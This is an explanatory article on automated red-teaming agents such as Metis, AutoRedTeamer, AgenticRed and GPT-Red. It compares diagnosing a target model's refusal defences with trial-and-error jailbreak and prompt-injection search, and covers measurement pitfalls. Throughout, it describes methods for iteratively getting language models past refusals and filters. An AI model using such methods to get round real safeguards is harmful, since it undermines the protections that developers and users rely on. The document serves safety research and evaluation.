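# Causal diagnosis of a model's defences by automated red-teaming agents, compared with trial and error

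## Refusals, defences and what an outside tester can see

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults so that developers can fix them before someone exploits them. In AI, the system is usually a large language model, which responds to written requests (prompts) with text, or a product built around one. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, describe red-teaming as systematic probing for safety failures, security vulnerabilities and violations of trust. Much of it concerns refusals. Developers want a model to refuse to help with a crime but to answer questions about the history of crime, so testers look for both harmful requests that it answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

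An automated red-teaming agent is an AI system that takes over the job of testing another AI system, called the target. It writes the prompts, reads the replies and decides what to try next. Some agents keep whatever scored well and vary it, while others try to work out why the target refused. *Metis* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), describes its agent as performing "causal diagnosis of a target's defense logic". The phrase implies that the agent can identify causes inside a system it sees only from outside. How far an agent can do this depends on what produces a refusal and how much of that process is visible to it.

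### Where a refusal comes from

A defence is whatever makes the target refuse. It can come from the model's training, from instructions the model receives with the prompt, or from a separate program that checks the model's input or output.

After a model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus, developers give it safety training, using example answers and human judgements of which answers are better. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, argues that the result is not a removable filter on a neutral core, because this training changes the same weights (the numbers a model learns) that hold the model's knowledge and skills. The model can also learn a cruder rule than its developers intended, such as refusing more often when a question contains a particular word. An experiment in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) used 256 harmful queries and five words common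 in them: drug, kill, money, steal and shoot. For each word, the researchers trained one version of the model, adding an explicit refusal statement only to the 51 or so training answers whose query contained that word. The other answers gave reasons without a refusal statement. The researchers then asked each version 250 harmless questions that look harmful, 50 per word. Each version complied less often with the questions containing its own word, and its behaviour on the rest hardly changed.

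System instructions are text that the company deploying the model places before the user's message, usually out of the user's sight. They can rule out a subject that the model would otherwise discuss. An outsider who gets no answer may not know whether a safety rule blocked it or the model was unable to give one. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators who receive the system instructions may be able to tell the difference.

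Filters are programs separate from the model, though they are often language models themselves. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Peering Behind the Shield*, describe the usual sequence. An input filter blocks the prompt or passes it on, the model answers or declines, and an output filter releases or withholds the answer. In their scheme, the user gets a refusal whichever stage produced it.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, show that a filter can account for most of a system's refusals. They generated one reply from a small open model to each of 250 safe prompts from XSTest, a benchmark of harmless questions that sound dangerous. They then used the stored replies to reconstruct what a user would have seen with and without a filter called Jev, so the model's own behaviour stayed fixed. Without the filter, they counted 3 refusals. With Jev checking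 inputs, they counted 27, of which 24 came from the filter and 3 from the model. A more lenient version, which sent doubtful cases to a second check on the output, produced 10 refusals, of which 1 came from the input check, 3 from the model and 6 from the output check. Both filtered versions blocked a question about choking an opponent in judo, one at the input and the other at the output.

### What the tester sees

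Whether the user can tell those reasons apart depends on the interface. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, developer documentation for its Claude models, lists three cases. When a classifier (a filter that sorts text into categories) intervenes, the response carries a refusal marker with a policy category and a short explanation. When the input fails a validation check, the developer gets an error code. When the model declines, the refusal arrives as ordinary text. According to Google's *Safety settings*, when a filter blocks content from a Gemini model, the call fails with an error and the content never arrives. Google's cloud service gives reasons for rejecting prompts, according to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, but these include "OTHER" and "unspecified".

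Developers see these signals, but users of a finished product may not, since Anthropic advises developers to write their own user-friendly refusal messages. Researchers who see the signals can use them to classify refusals. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, separates system-level refusals, where the request ends in an error or no output, from model-level refusals, where the model writes that it declines.

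Strictly, black-box access means the tester can send inputs and read replies but cannot see the model's weights, hidden instructions or activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a prompt). In practice, researchers use the term more loosely. Charnock and colleagues also count access to the model's raw reasoning text and the ability to switch safety classifiers on and off. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds a category called outside-the-box access, which covers documents, logs and source code. Charnock and colleagues classify querying a version of the model without refusal training as black-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* classifies it as outside-the-box access.

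| What the tester gets | What it can add to a diagnosis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text | Whether the target refused, and in what words | Black-box |
| Error code or stated category | Which component stopped the exchange, where the provider reports it | Comes with the ordinary response |
| Raw reasoning text | Considerations missing from the reply | Black-box (Charnock and colleagues) |
| A switch for the filters | Whether the refusal disappears without them | Black-box (Charnock and colleagues) |
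| The filters' own verdicts; probabilities of output words | How near a prompt came to the line | Grey-box (Charnock and colleagues) |
| Full activations, with the ability to change them | Which internal computation matters | White-box (Charnock and colleagues) |
| Logs and documentation | What the system did and how its makers built it | Outside-the-box (*Frontier AI Auditing*) |

Many recent models produce reasoning text before their final answer. Some providers show it in full, some show a summary and some hide it. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, compared reasoning and final answers on the 99 topics it found most often censored. For nearly all of them, the reasoning contained many more words relevant to the prompt than the answer did, so a tester who read only the answers would have missed that the model had taken up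 the subject and then dropped it. A summary may leave out some of this evidence, and even the full text does not necessarily describe the computation that led to the refusal.

When the target is itself an agent, meaning a model that can run searches or edit files, a tester learns the most from the full record of its actions. A refusal in the final message looks the same whether the target stopped immediately or did half the work first.

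So two black-box studies can rest on quite different evidence. The Metis agent sees the target's reply and feedback from an evaluator, a second model that scores the reply and suggests what to change. This feedback only comments on the reply and gives the agent no further access to the target. Yang and colleagues could only query the systems they tested, but they had their own copies of the filters they were looking for. A tester who can switch a filter off has even more evidence, because they can compare results for the same prompt with and without the defence, as Cognetti and Krishnamachari did.

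### Three claims a diagnosis can make

A diagnosis is a stated hypothesis about why the target refused, meant to predict how it will respond to new inputs. Suppose a target refuses the question "How do I kill a frozen program?" A tester might draw any of three conclusions, each needing stronger evidence than the one before. The first is that the word "kill" made refusal more likely. This is a claim about an input-level cause, a feature of the prompt that alters the probability of refusal when deliberately changed. The second is that an input filter stopped the question, which is a claim about the kind of defence. The third is that the target classed the question as violent and refused for that reason. This is a claim about an internal mechanism, the computation inside the target that produced the refusal.

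Counting refusals is not enough to show that a word triggers them. A tester might go through a thousand logged prompts and find that the target refuses those containing "kill" more often than the others. This association could arise because people who write "kill" more often ask about violence, in which case the target may be reacting to the subject rather than the word. To find out, the tester has to intervene by changing only the word, asking how to kill a frozen program and then how to stop a frozen program. Replies vary between runs, so the tester needs to run each version several times. If $r(x)$ is the probability that the target refuses prompt $x$, and $x'$ is the same prompt with the one word replaced, the effect of the word in that prompt is $r(x) - r(x')$. In a hypothetical test, 6 refusals in 10 runs with "kill" and 1 in 10 with "stop" would give a rough estimate of 50 percentage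 points.

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, ran this kind of test on eight open models. They took harmless prompts that a model refused, replaced one word with a synonym that had no association with harm, and collected ten replies to each version. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model. Replacing an inert word in the same way changed the rate by at most 2 points, which they could not distinguish from zero, so the drop was not just an effect of editing the prompt. The comparison needs only replies, but they used the models' activations to help choose which words to replace, and a black-box tester would have to find those words some other way. Guessing may not work well. They also chose by hand 24 words that they expected to lower refusal when added to a prompt. None of the six classes of words lowered it, and one raised it.

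None of this shows which defence reacted. In a product with an input filter, swapping a word could change whether the filter blocks the prompt, how the model responds, or both, and the tester would see the same drop in refusals. To identify the kind of defence, the tester needs evidence that would differ between these cases, such as a reliable error code or the result of switching the filter off. The wording of a refusal is weaker evidence, because a developer can give a filter's refusals any wording.

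Knowing which component produced a refusal does not establish the mechanism inside it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports cases in which Llama 2 refused harmless instructions even though a measure taken from its activations placed them on the harmless side. On this evidence, an outsider would be wrong to give the natural explanation, that the model took the request to be harmful. A finding about one model also may not hold for another. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) examined four models and found that refusal depended on harm in two of them and on broader moral content in a third, while the result for the fourth was unclear. The evidence for one of the two harm-based models was only correlational, so even a tester who can see inside the network has to distinguish association from the effect of an intervention.

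Zhang and colleagues identified a pattern in the models' activations that harm-related words tend to produce, then added it while each model processed an unchanged prompt. The refusal rate rose by 4 to 39 points across the eight models. Subtracting the pattern while the models processed prompts with an added harm word lowered the rate, and random patterns of the same size changed it by at most 2 points. This is good evidence that the pattern contributes to refusals, although it does not rule out other causes. The experiment required access to the models' internals, which an agent like Metis lacks.

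### Success rate, judge and budget

Red-teaming usually measures attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which a judge records a success within the allowed budget. Both the judge and the budget can change this number a great deal. ASR doesn't measure whether the agent understood the defence, since an agent can succeed with a mistaken idea of how the defence works or fail despite understanding it correctly.

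Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name "attack success rate" (ASR) is misleading, because ASR counts goals reached rather than successful attempts. An agent that fails nine times and succeeds on the tenth has a perfect score for that goal. The definition therefore includes the agent's budget, meaning the number of queries, conversational turns or tokens (word fragments) it may use. If each try has an independent probability $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. With a 1% chance per try, 392 tries give 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because an earlier study compared one method's rate based on the best of 392 replies (89%) with a rival's rate based on a single reply (31%), as though the two rates measured the same thing.

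The judge is whoever or whatever decides that an attempt succeeded: a person, a list of phrases to search for, or another language model. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes. For one try per goal, the expected result is

$$\text{ASR} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

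Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two targets, both with a true attack success rate (ASR) of 50%, and a judge that classifies 80% of each target's replies correctly. The expected measured ASR is 60% for one target and 46% for the other, only because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two.

Refusals also need a judge, and a refusal is not simply the opposite of a successful attack. Cognetti and Krishnamachari counted three refusals in the unfiltered model, but one was an answer to a question about pineapples joining political parties that their list of refusal phrases had wrongly matched. When one of them checked 40 replies to harmful prompts that the program had recorded as answered, 6 were safe. A diagnosis based on labels like these can explain a refusal that never happened.

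The Metis experiments allowed the agent five turns per request. The language model GPT-4o judged the results, and only its top score of 10 counted as a success. Human experts agreed with its judgements 76.8% of the time. The same evaluator also supplied the feedback that guided the agent, so the agent could learn what scores well with the judge as well as what gets past the target. Zhou and colleagues report an average attack success rate (ASR) of 89.2% on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. This is the share of requests for which GPT-4o gave a 10 within five turns, averaged over ten targets.

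A low ASR needs the same care. If a failure occurs once in a thousand tries, a tester with 100 independent tries will miss it about 90% of the time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses such rare events and when more data would or would not close the gap in the evidence.

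## Trial-and-error search and a fair comparison with diagnosis

Black-box access limits what a tester can see but doesn't determine how the tester decides what to try next. The Metis agent has only black-box access to the target, yet Zhou and colleagues have it write down a view of the defence before each attempt. Some trial-and-error methods, however, need the target's weights. Dheekonda and colleagues describe attacks that use gradients to improve a prompt step by step, without requiring an explanation of the refusal. Gradients measure how small changes to the input would alter the output. A comparison of diagnosis with trial and error therefore has to give both the same access, or it may only measure the advantage of seeing more.

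Trial-and-error search means choosing each new attempt based on how earlier ones scored, without stating and testing an explanation of why they failed. The methods differ in the signal they use and in what they keep from one attempt to the next.

### Searching over prompts

In repeated sampling, the tester sends the same prompt many times, or many variants of it, and stops when the judge records a success. Each attempt yields only a pass or fail, and nothing carries over to the next. The kind of variation can matter more than the number of tries. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) compares two ways of varying prompts against the same defence on the same small open model. Between the first query and the hundredth, ASR rose from 4.7% to 67.0% with one method and by 3 points with the other.

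Refinement uses more of the target's reply. A second language model, the attacker, reads the reply and the judge's score, then rewrites the prompt, keeping the history of the exchange. PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) works this way. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) writes several versions at each step, drops the weak ones and continues from the rest. Evolutionary search keeps a population of prompts, changes or combines them at random, and carries the highest-scoring ones into the next round.

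These methods can find a prompt that works without showing why it works. Suppose a target refuses "How do I kill a frozen program?" and an attacker model rewrites it as "My spreadsheet has stopped responding, how do I close it?" The target answers and the search ends. The rewrite removed the word "kill", named a kind of program and added a reason for asking, all at once, so the tester doesn't know which change mattered.

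### Remembering what worked: AutoRedTeamer

Refinement normally starts over with each test case. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the Metis team, built *AutoRedTeamer*, which uses what it learned from earlier test cases in later ones. One agent reads research papers and turns the attacks they describe into code. Another chooses attacks from the resulting library for each test case.

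The agent's memory has three parts. The first stores past test cases and the attacks the agent chose for them. The second tracks each attack's success rate, how many queries it takes and how often it has been used. The third lists what the agent has already tried on the current case. When a new case arrives, the agent looks up similar past cases and the combinations of attacks that worked well on them.

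The agent also writes a justification for each choice, linking the attack to a weakness it sees in the test case. This resembles a diagnosis, but the memory tracks results, so a success raises the attack's success rate whether or not the justification was right.

The researchers tested the system on 240 HarmBench requests, using models from 2024 or earlier. Its ASR was 82% on Llama-3.1-70B and 28% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 4% for PAIR and 5% for TAP on the same model. On GPT-4o its ASR was 69%, below the 76% of AutoDAN-Turbo, another method that accumulates strategies.

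### Searching over whole attack systems: AgenticRed

Yuan, Nöther and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTICRED*, applied evolutionary search to the programs that produce prompts. A language model called the meta agent (here GPT-5) wrote complete attack programs, and each program's fitness was its attack success rate (ASR). In each of ten generations, the meta agent wrote three programs. The researchers tried each on 16 requests, ran the best one on 50, and added it to an archive that the meta agent consulted before writing new programs. Two further memories stored failed and successful prompts, which helped later programs avoid repeating failures.

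The best programs reached 96% on Llama-2-7B, 98% on Llama-3-8B and 100% on Qwen3-8B. The best of the other methods reached 60%, 88% and 83%. These are small open models, and Llama 2 dates from 2023. However, a program developed against Llama 2 also reached 100% on GPT-5.1, 88% on GPT-5.2 and 48% on Claude Haiku 4.5 without further adjustment. Yuan and colleagues took the competing figures for commercial models from another paper instead of rerunning those methods, so the size of the lead on commercial models is uncertain.

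The program needed 94 queries per success on GPT-5.1 and 736 on Haiku 4.5. A program evolved against Qwen3-8B scored 44% on Haiku with 53 queries per success. The first program scored four points higher on Haiku, with about fourteen times as many queries per success.

Yuan and colleagues also changed parts of the pipeline to see what each contributed. With one candidate per generation instead of three, the best score was 6% lower. When they removed the stronger of the two human-designed systems from the starting archive, progress stopped after the second generation. The search also kept repeating ideas, with one technique appearing in all ten generations. The researchers attribute this repetition to the red-teaming papers in the meta agent's training data.

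### Learning by reward: GPT-Red

OpenAI's GPT-Red, published in July 2026, stores what it learns in its own weights. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes training it by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The training concentrated on prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the target reads, such as a web page or an email. The target should ignore the planted text and finish its original task, so a good defence does not necessarily produce a visible refusal. GPT-Red also trained, less extensively, on getting models to answer requests they should refuse.

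In each round, GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the target, reads the result and revises the attack. It earns a reward only if the version it finally submits makes the target fail and follows the rules of the exercise, such as changing only one part of a web page. The targets train at the same time and earn rewards for resisting attacks and completing their tasks, so an attack that works early in training may stop working later.

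Wallace and colleagues call GPT-Red's access black-box, but GPT-Red sometimes receives the full record of the target's actions and often the probabilities of its output words. Charnock and colleagues would class this access as grey-box.

One of their experiments tested whether it helps to learn from replies. They gave an attacker with no special training a fixed number of queries, to use either as independent attempts or in sequence with earlier results visible. The sequential attempts had a higher ASR, and the gap widened with more queries. Feedback was therefore useful, but the attacker did not necessarily have a correct explanation, because an attacker can also improve by keeping whatever brought the target closer to failing.

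In another experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of the attacker against nine targets, then replayed the attacks it found for one target against the other eight. Some of these attacks failed. The researchers conclude that the attacker had learned to inspect each target and adapt to it. If so, an agent can fit its attempts to a particular defence even though its reward never depends on explaining that defence.

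OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that the GPT-Red agent succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from a prompt-injection competition, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Some of this gap is due to access to the target. GPT-5.5, the model OpenAI built GPT-Red from, did about as well as the humans when it wrote attacks without querying the target, and much better when it could query the target. Wallace and colleagues add that humans may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not consider.

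### What eventual success proves

Every method above gets more than one try, and so does a diagnosing agent. At $p = 5\%$ per try, the earlier formula for independent tries, $1-(1-p)^n$, gives these chances of at least one success in 5 and in 20 tries:

$$1-0.95^{5} \approx 23\%, \qquad 1-0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

An agent might write a new diagnosis before each of twenty attempts to get the frozen-program question answered. If every diagnosis is irrelevant and each attempt has a 5% chance of success regardless, the agent will still succeed at least once 64% of the time. The log will then end with a diagnosis followed by a success, and a reader could easily conclude that the diagnosis caused the success.

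A success is stronger evidence for a diagnosis when it takes fewer attempts. Suppose a correct diagnosis would raise the chance of success per attempt to 50%, while a wrong one would leave it at 5%. A success on the first attempt after the diagnosis is then ten times as likely if the diagnosis is correct. At least one success in twenty attempts is almost certain with a correct diagnosis and 64% likely with a wrong one, a ratio of only about 1.6. If the first success comes on the twentieth attempt, the result is strong evidence against the diagnosis, because nineteen failures in a row would almost never happen with a correct one.

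Real attempts are seldom independent, and $p$ varies between questions. If half the questions have a 10% chance per try and the other half have none, the average is still 5%, but twenty tries will succeed on 44% of the questions instead of the 64% the formula predicts. A tester who wants to know what plain repetition would have achieved has to run it, because the formula and an average success rate are not enough to work it out.

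### From search to diagnosis in four questions

Many agents combine search with some form of explanation, so it is more useful to place a method on a continuum than to sort it into one of two boxes. Four questions do this:

- Does the agent state an explanation for the refusal?
- Does it do so before the attempt that the explanation is supposed to guide?
- Does it choose attempts whose results would differ depending on which explanation is right?
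- Does it keep the explanation and test it again on new cases?

| Method | Stated? | Before the attempt? | Attempts separate explanations? | Kept and retested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | No | No | No | No |
| Refinement, tree search | Optional | Optional | Not by design | No, keeps prompts and scores |
| AutoRedTeamer | Yes, to justify an attack | Yes | Not by design | No, keeps cases and success rates |
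| AgenticRed | Reasons for a program's design | Yes | No, selects by ASR | No, keeps programs, prompts and scores |
| GPT-Red | Not required | Not required | Not required | No, keeps changed weights |
| Metis | Yes | Yes | Not by design, aims at success | Revised during one conversation |

The first two conditions are easy to satisfy, because a language model will write a plausible reason whenever a developer's instructions call for one. Separating explanations takes queries to the target. Suppose the target refused the frozen-program question either because of the word "kill" or because its system instructions rule out technical support. Asking "How do I stop a frozen program?" would separate these explanations, because the target should answer if the word caused the refusal and refuse if the subject did. Asking "How do I kill a frozen program on a laptop?" would not, because the target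 should refuse under either explanation.

An agent trained only by reward can still learn to ask informative questions. In one exercise, GPT-Red worked out the target's secret number by repeatedly dividing the remaining possibilities. This tested competing hypotheses efficiently, although they were about a number rather than why the target refused.

### What a fair comparison needs

A diagnosing agent's higher score can be credited to its diagnosis only if the search method had the same budget. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a ranking that reversed when the budgets changed. Against the open model Vicuna, the DeepInception method scored 32% with one reply per request, and a method that rewrites prompts scored 64% with five separate runs of up to five rewrites. When the researchers allowed DeepInception five replies and the rewriting method only one run, the scores became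 66% and 16%. They do not claim that repeated runs would give the same gap, and they note that having fewer starting points also changed which prompts the rewriting method explored.

Even when two methods receive the same number of replies from the target, their total computation differs, because the rewriting method also calls models to revise and evaluate its prompts. Diagnosis raises the same problem, since an agent can write pages of analysis before each of five queries and the count will still show only five. *Fair ASR* (2026) favours a shared limit on calls to the target, partly because outsiders generally cannot find out how much computation a closed model uses. A comparison of diagnosis with search should apply that limit and also give both methods the same number of attacker and judge tokens, which the tester can count.

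The benchmark *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) keeps each method's original settings to reproduce it faithfully, and plots ASR against tokens per query. Another, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), lists a query budget for each family of attacks, from 5 to 80 queries per run. Both are better than reporting ASR alone, but neither could show whether diagnosis beats search, because the methods would still use different numbers of queries or tokens.

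A fair comparison also has to include failures and preparation. Zhou and colleagues averaged Metis's resource use over successful attacks only, which can mislead. Suppose a method solves 20 cases out of 100 with 2 queries each and uses 50 queries on each of the other 80. It averages 2 queries over its successes, but its total is 4,040 queries, or 202 per success. Preparation can require even more queries. AutoRedTeamer's comparison lists 8 queries per test case for AutoDAN-Turbo on Llama-3.1-70B, plus 60,000 beforehand, which adds 250 per case when spread over 240 cases. Training GPT-Red used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent production models.

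Diagnosis and trial-and-error search should be compared using the same attacker model. When Yuan and colleagues gave AgenticRed a weaker attacker model, its attack success rate fell although the pipeline was unchanged. If the diagnosing agent runs on a stronger model than the trial-and-error agent, the model may account for the whole difference in their results.

The judge that decides the final score should be independent of the one that guided the attempts. Metis used the same evaluator for both. Longer searches also make false successes more likely. If a judge wrongly passes 2% of failed attempts and its errors are independent, it will pass at least one attempt in 33% of twenty-attempt searches where every attempt failed. When five people rated 200 replies to check AgenticRed's judge, the judge had passed a quarter of the replies that most raters considered failures. AgenticRed still outperformed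 the other methods when Yuan and colleagues rescored the attacks with a second judge, StrongREJECT.

Testers should then use cases that played no part in developing the method. Yuan and colleagues set aside HarmBench requests for this purpose, and OpenAI held out whole scenarios. Search methods and diagnoses can both be scored on new cases, but only a diagnosis can also be tested on its predictions. For example, if an agent blames the word "kill" for the frozen-program refusal, it should predict how the target will respond to "How do I kill weeds in a patio?" before anyone sends the question.

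The last requirement is a control that separates the effect of a diagnosis's content from the effect of writing it. Explaining a failure gives a model more text to work with and more computation before its next attempt, either of which might help even if the explanation is wrong. Removing the diagnosis also removes the extra text and computation, so a better control gives the agent a diagnosis of similar length and style from a different test case. If most refusals share a cause, a diagnosis from another case may happen to be right, so some runs should use deliberately wrong ones. The tester also has to check that the agent's attempts follow the diagnosis supplied, because otherwise the results don't show whether its content matters.

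Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of cases with its own diagnoses, 57% with shuffled ones and 40% with none. Writing or reading a diagnosis seems to help a good deal, but only 3 points depend on having the right one. With 100 separate cases in each group, the standard error of the 3-point difference is about 7 points, so the experiment could not distinguish it from zero.

### The case for search

Trial and error can work without a correct theory of the defence. A tester who has misunderstood a filter can still find a prompt that gets past it, and a bad guess wastes a few queries but does not determine all the later ones. Diagnosis can narrow the search too early. An agent that wrongly attributes a refusal to one word may use up its queries on synonyms when the real cause is the subject, the system instructions or something it has not considered.

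Search can also find failures that nobody would have hypothesised. An early version of GPT-Red found a class of prompt injection that was new to OpenAI, although another research group discovered it independently at about the same time. According to OpenAI, these attacks succeeded against GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time.

Developers can act on such a discovery before they understand it. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6, and the success rate for that class fell below 10%. The training also carried over to some attacks and tasks that Wallace and colleagues had held out. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of those attempts. A large supply of successful attacks may be more useful than a few good explanations to a developer who mainly needs many varied training examples.

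In early experiments with a single target, the attackers often settled on a narrow set of strategies, much as AgenticRed's programs did. Wallace and colleagues responded by training against many targets. Yuan and colleagues rewarded successful prompts for differing from earlier ones, and the attacks became steadily more varied. Both methods change which attacks are rewarded, and neither requires the agent to know why an attack worked.

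## Forming a hypothesis from the target's replies

With black-box access, an agent's main evidence about a defence is the target's replies. The Metis agent uses two language models to interpret them, the evaluator already mentioned and an attacker. The attacker reads the conversation, writes down a hypothesis about why the target refused and composes the next prompt. Neither model's weights change during a test, so whatever the agent learns about the target is in the text the two models exchange.

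### One turn of the Metis loop

Zhou and colleagues write $\mathcal{D}$ for the hidden defence. On turn $t$ the attacker sends a prompt $x_t$ and the target returns a reply $y_t$. The evaluator then produces feedback $f_t = (S_t, J_t, M_t)$, where $S_t$ is a score from 0 to 10, $J_t$ a written justification and $M_t$ a suggestion for the next attempt. The attacker starts each turn by revising $b$, its belief about the defence:

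$$b_t \leftarrow \text{Reason}(b_{t-1},\, y_{t-1},\, f_{t-1}).$$

"Reason" stands for a call to the attacker model. From the belief the attacker derives a strategy $\sigma_t$, a short description of its next approach, with the help of $\mathcal{P}_{\text{seed}}$, a list of ten known approaches. It then turns the strategy into a prompt, taking into account the conversation so far, $H_t$:

$$\sigma_t \leftarrow \pi_{\text{plan}}(b_t, \mathcal{P}_{\text{seed}}), \qquad x_t \sim \pi_{\text{gen}}(x \mid \sigma_t, H_t).$$

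The loop ends when the evaluator gives a 10 or the turns run out.

For example, when the target refuses the question "How do I kill a frozen program?", the evaluator gives the refusal a 0 and recommends a different approach. The attacker writes that the target probably treats "kill" as a sign of violence, so it switches to plain technical language and asks how to close a program that has stopped responding. If the target answers, the evaluator gives a 10 and the loop ends. The answer fits the attacker's hypothesis, but a target that refuses a fraction of such questions at random could also have answered this one.

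The evaluator's instructions include the goal, the last prompt and the reply, but not the attacker's diagnosis or strategy. The evaluator can therefore tell the attacker that an attempt fell short, but not that the attacker's diagnosis was wrong. It suggests changing approach after a low score, building on partial progress after a middling one, and asking for the missing parts after a high one. All of this advice is about reaching the goal, and the attacker can follow it without learning which defence it faces.

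Zhou and colleagues describe the attacker as comparing the reply it expected with the reply it got. However, the attacker outputs a diagnosis, a strategy and a prompt, and is not required to write down an expected reply, so it can wait until it has seen the result to decide what it had expected.

### The decision process behind the notation

The formulas come from the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of acting on incomplete information. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) set out the usual version in *Belief-State Engine*. The world is in a state that the agent cannot see. The agent takes actions and receives observations and rewards. A transition function gives the probability that an action moves the world from one state to another, and an observation function gives the probability of each observation in each state. The agent keeps a belief, which is a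 probability for every possible state, and uses the two functions to update it after each observation. This belief contains all the information from the history that the agent needs to choose its next action.

In Metis, the hidden state is the conversation together with the defence, the action is the next prompt, the observation is the reply plus the feedback, and the reward measures how fully the reply meets the goal. This definition omits the transition and observation functions, which *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) includes in its definition for language-model agents in simulated environments. Zhou and colleagues write that the reply depends on the prompt and the defence, but they have no way to calculate how.

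The missing observation function is the more serious gap. To move belief from "a keyword filter" towards "the system instructions", an agent needs some idea of how likely the observed refusal would be under each. Metis does not compute these likelihoods. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the belief "qualitative" and the update "Bayesian-inspired", and saying they write $P(\mathcal{D}\mid H_t)$ for notational clarity. Their pseudocode starts from a uniform belief over defences, but the paper never lists those defences. In practice the belief is a paragraph of text. The attacker is instructed to identify the target's dominant defence principle, which encourages it to name one explanation instead of weighing several.

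The pseudocode also differs from the update formula. It derives $b_t$ from the history and the latest feedback, without $b_{t-1}$, and the stored history contains prompts, replies and feedback but no earlier beliefs. An agent built this way writes a new diagnosis each turn without seeing its previous ones, so it could return to an explanation that has already failed.

Written beliefs can be more exact than this. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) describes an agent whose belief is a set of short claims, each with a probability expressed in words. One model maintains the claims and another acts on them. *PABU* (2026) also uses a compact written belief but leaves the probabilities implicit, on the grounds that in practice neither the environment's rules nor the ideal way to form a belief is known. Explicit probabilities would let a reader follow an agent's confidence from turn to turn, though they can be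 as wrong as beliefs written in prose.

A written belief can also make no difference to what an agent does. Chattopadhayay and Halder had GPT-4o play a game in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors. The agent can open a door at once or take a small penalty to listen for another clue, and each clue is right 85% of the time. GPT-4o won 32 of 40 games both without a written belief and with one it kept in its own words, and it never listened in either condition. When a separate program supplied exact probabilities, GPT-4o listened and won 38. It won only 21 of 25 games with the same set-up in another batch, so the advantage is uncertain. On a larger task, the three versions showed no clear difference in average reward.

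### Advice in place of a gradient

Zhou and colleagues call the evaluator's feedback a "semantic gradient" and write it as $\nabla_{\text{sem}} \approx \mathcal{E}(y_t, \mathcal{G})$, where $\mathcal{E}$ is the evaluator and $\mathcal{G}$ the goal. The feedback is advice from a language model that has read one exchange. The advice may be good, but following it is not guaranteed to bring the attacker closer to an answer, whereas a small enough step in the direction given by a calculated gradient will improve the result.

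Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested the same analogy on a different task, in which a language model rewrote its own instructions after reading feedback on questions it had answered. If such feedback worked like a gradient, feedback based on wrong answers should push the instructions in the wrong direction. The researchers replaced the correct answers with wrong ones on three sets of problems: expert-level science questions, a logic puzzle about liars, and arithmetic with invented operators. Accuracy did not fall significantly on any of them, but it did fall on the logic puzzle in some runs when they left out the answers.

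Melcer and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the feedback mostly prompted general improvements, such as reasoning step by step, and seldom taught anything specific to a question. Their main comparisons had about a 79% chance of detecting a large effect, so they could have missed a smaller one. Rewriting instructions for exam questions also differs from red-teaming. But the result shows that an agent can improve by using feedback whose content is false, which matters for interpreting Metis's scores.

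### Results on ten targets

On HarmBench, Metis had an average ASR of 89.2%. The next best method, from *X-Teaming* (2025), divides the work among several language-model agents and averaged 82.0%. Metis had the higher ASR on every target. Its lead was 29 points on GPT-5-chat (78% against 49%), which accounts for 40% of the total difference across the ten models, and ranged from 2 to 11 points on the other nine.

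Metis averaged 85.8% on a second set of requests, AdvBench. It scored only 48% there on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while two older multi-turn methods scored 72% and 74%. The AdvBench comparison does not include X-Teaming.

The token counts cover five of the ten targets. Metis used on average 8.2 times fewer tokens per successful attack than X-Teaming, from 3.3 times fewer on OpenAI's o1 to 11.4 times fewer on Grok-3. X-Teaming follows several plans in parallel, and its count includes all of them, while Metis conducts a single conversation. Much of the difference could therefore come from running one line of attack instead of several, rather than from diagnosis. X-Teaming also has components that check replies and revise prompts, so comparing the two systems doesn't isolate the effect of diagnosis.

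The targets were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, o1, GPT-5-chat, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-3, two Llama 3 models and a small Qwen2.5 model. Newer models have since replaced all ten, so these percentages don't indicate how current models would perform.

### What the ablations removed

Zhou and colleagues ran an ablation on three targets, removing one part of the agent at a time to see which parts mattered. On Claude 3.7, ASR fell from 86% to 66% without the attacker's reasoning and to 46% without the evaluator's suggestions. The table compares these results with those of the complete agent limited to one turn.

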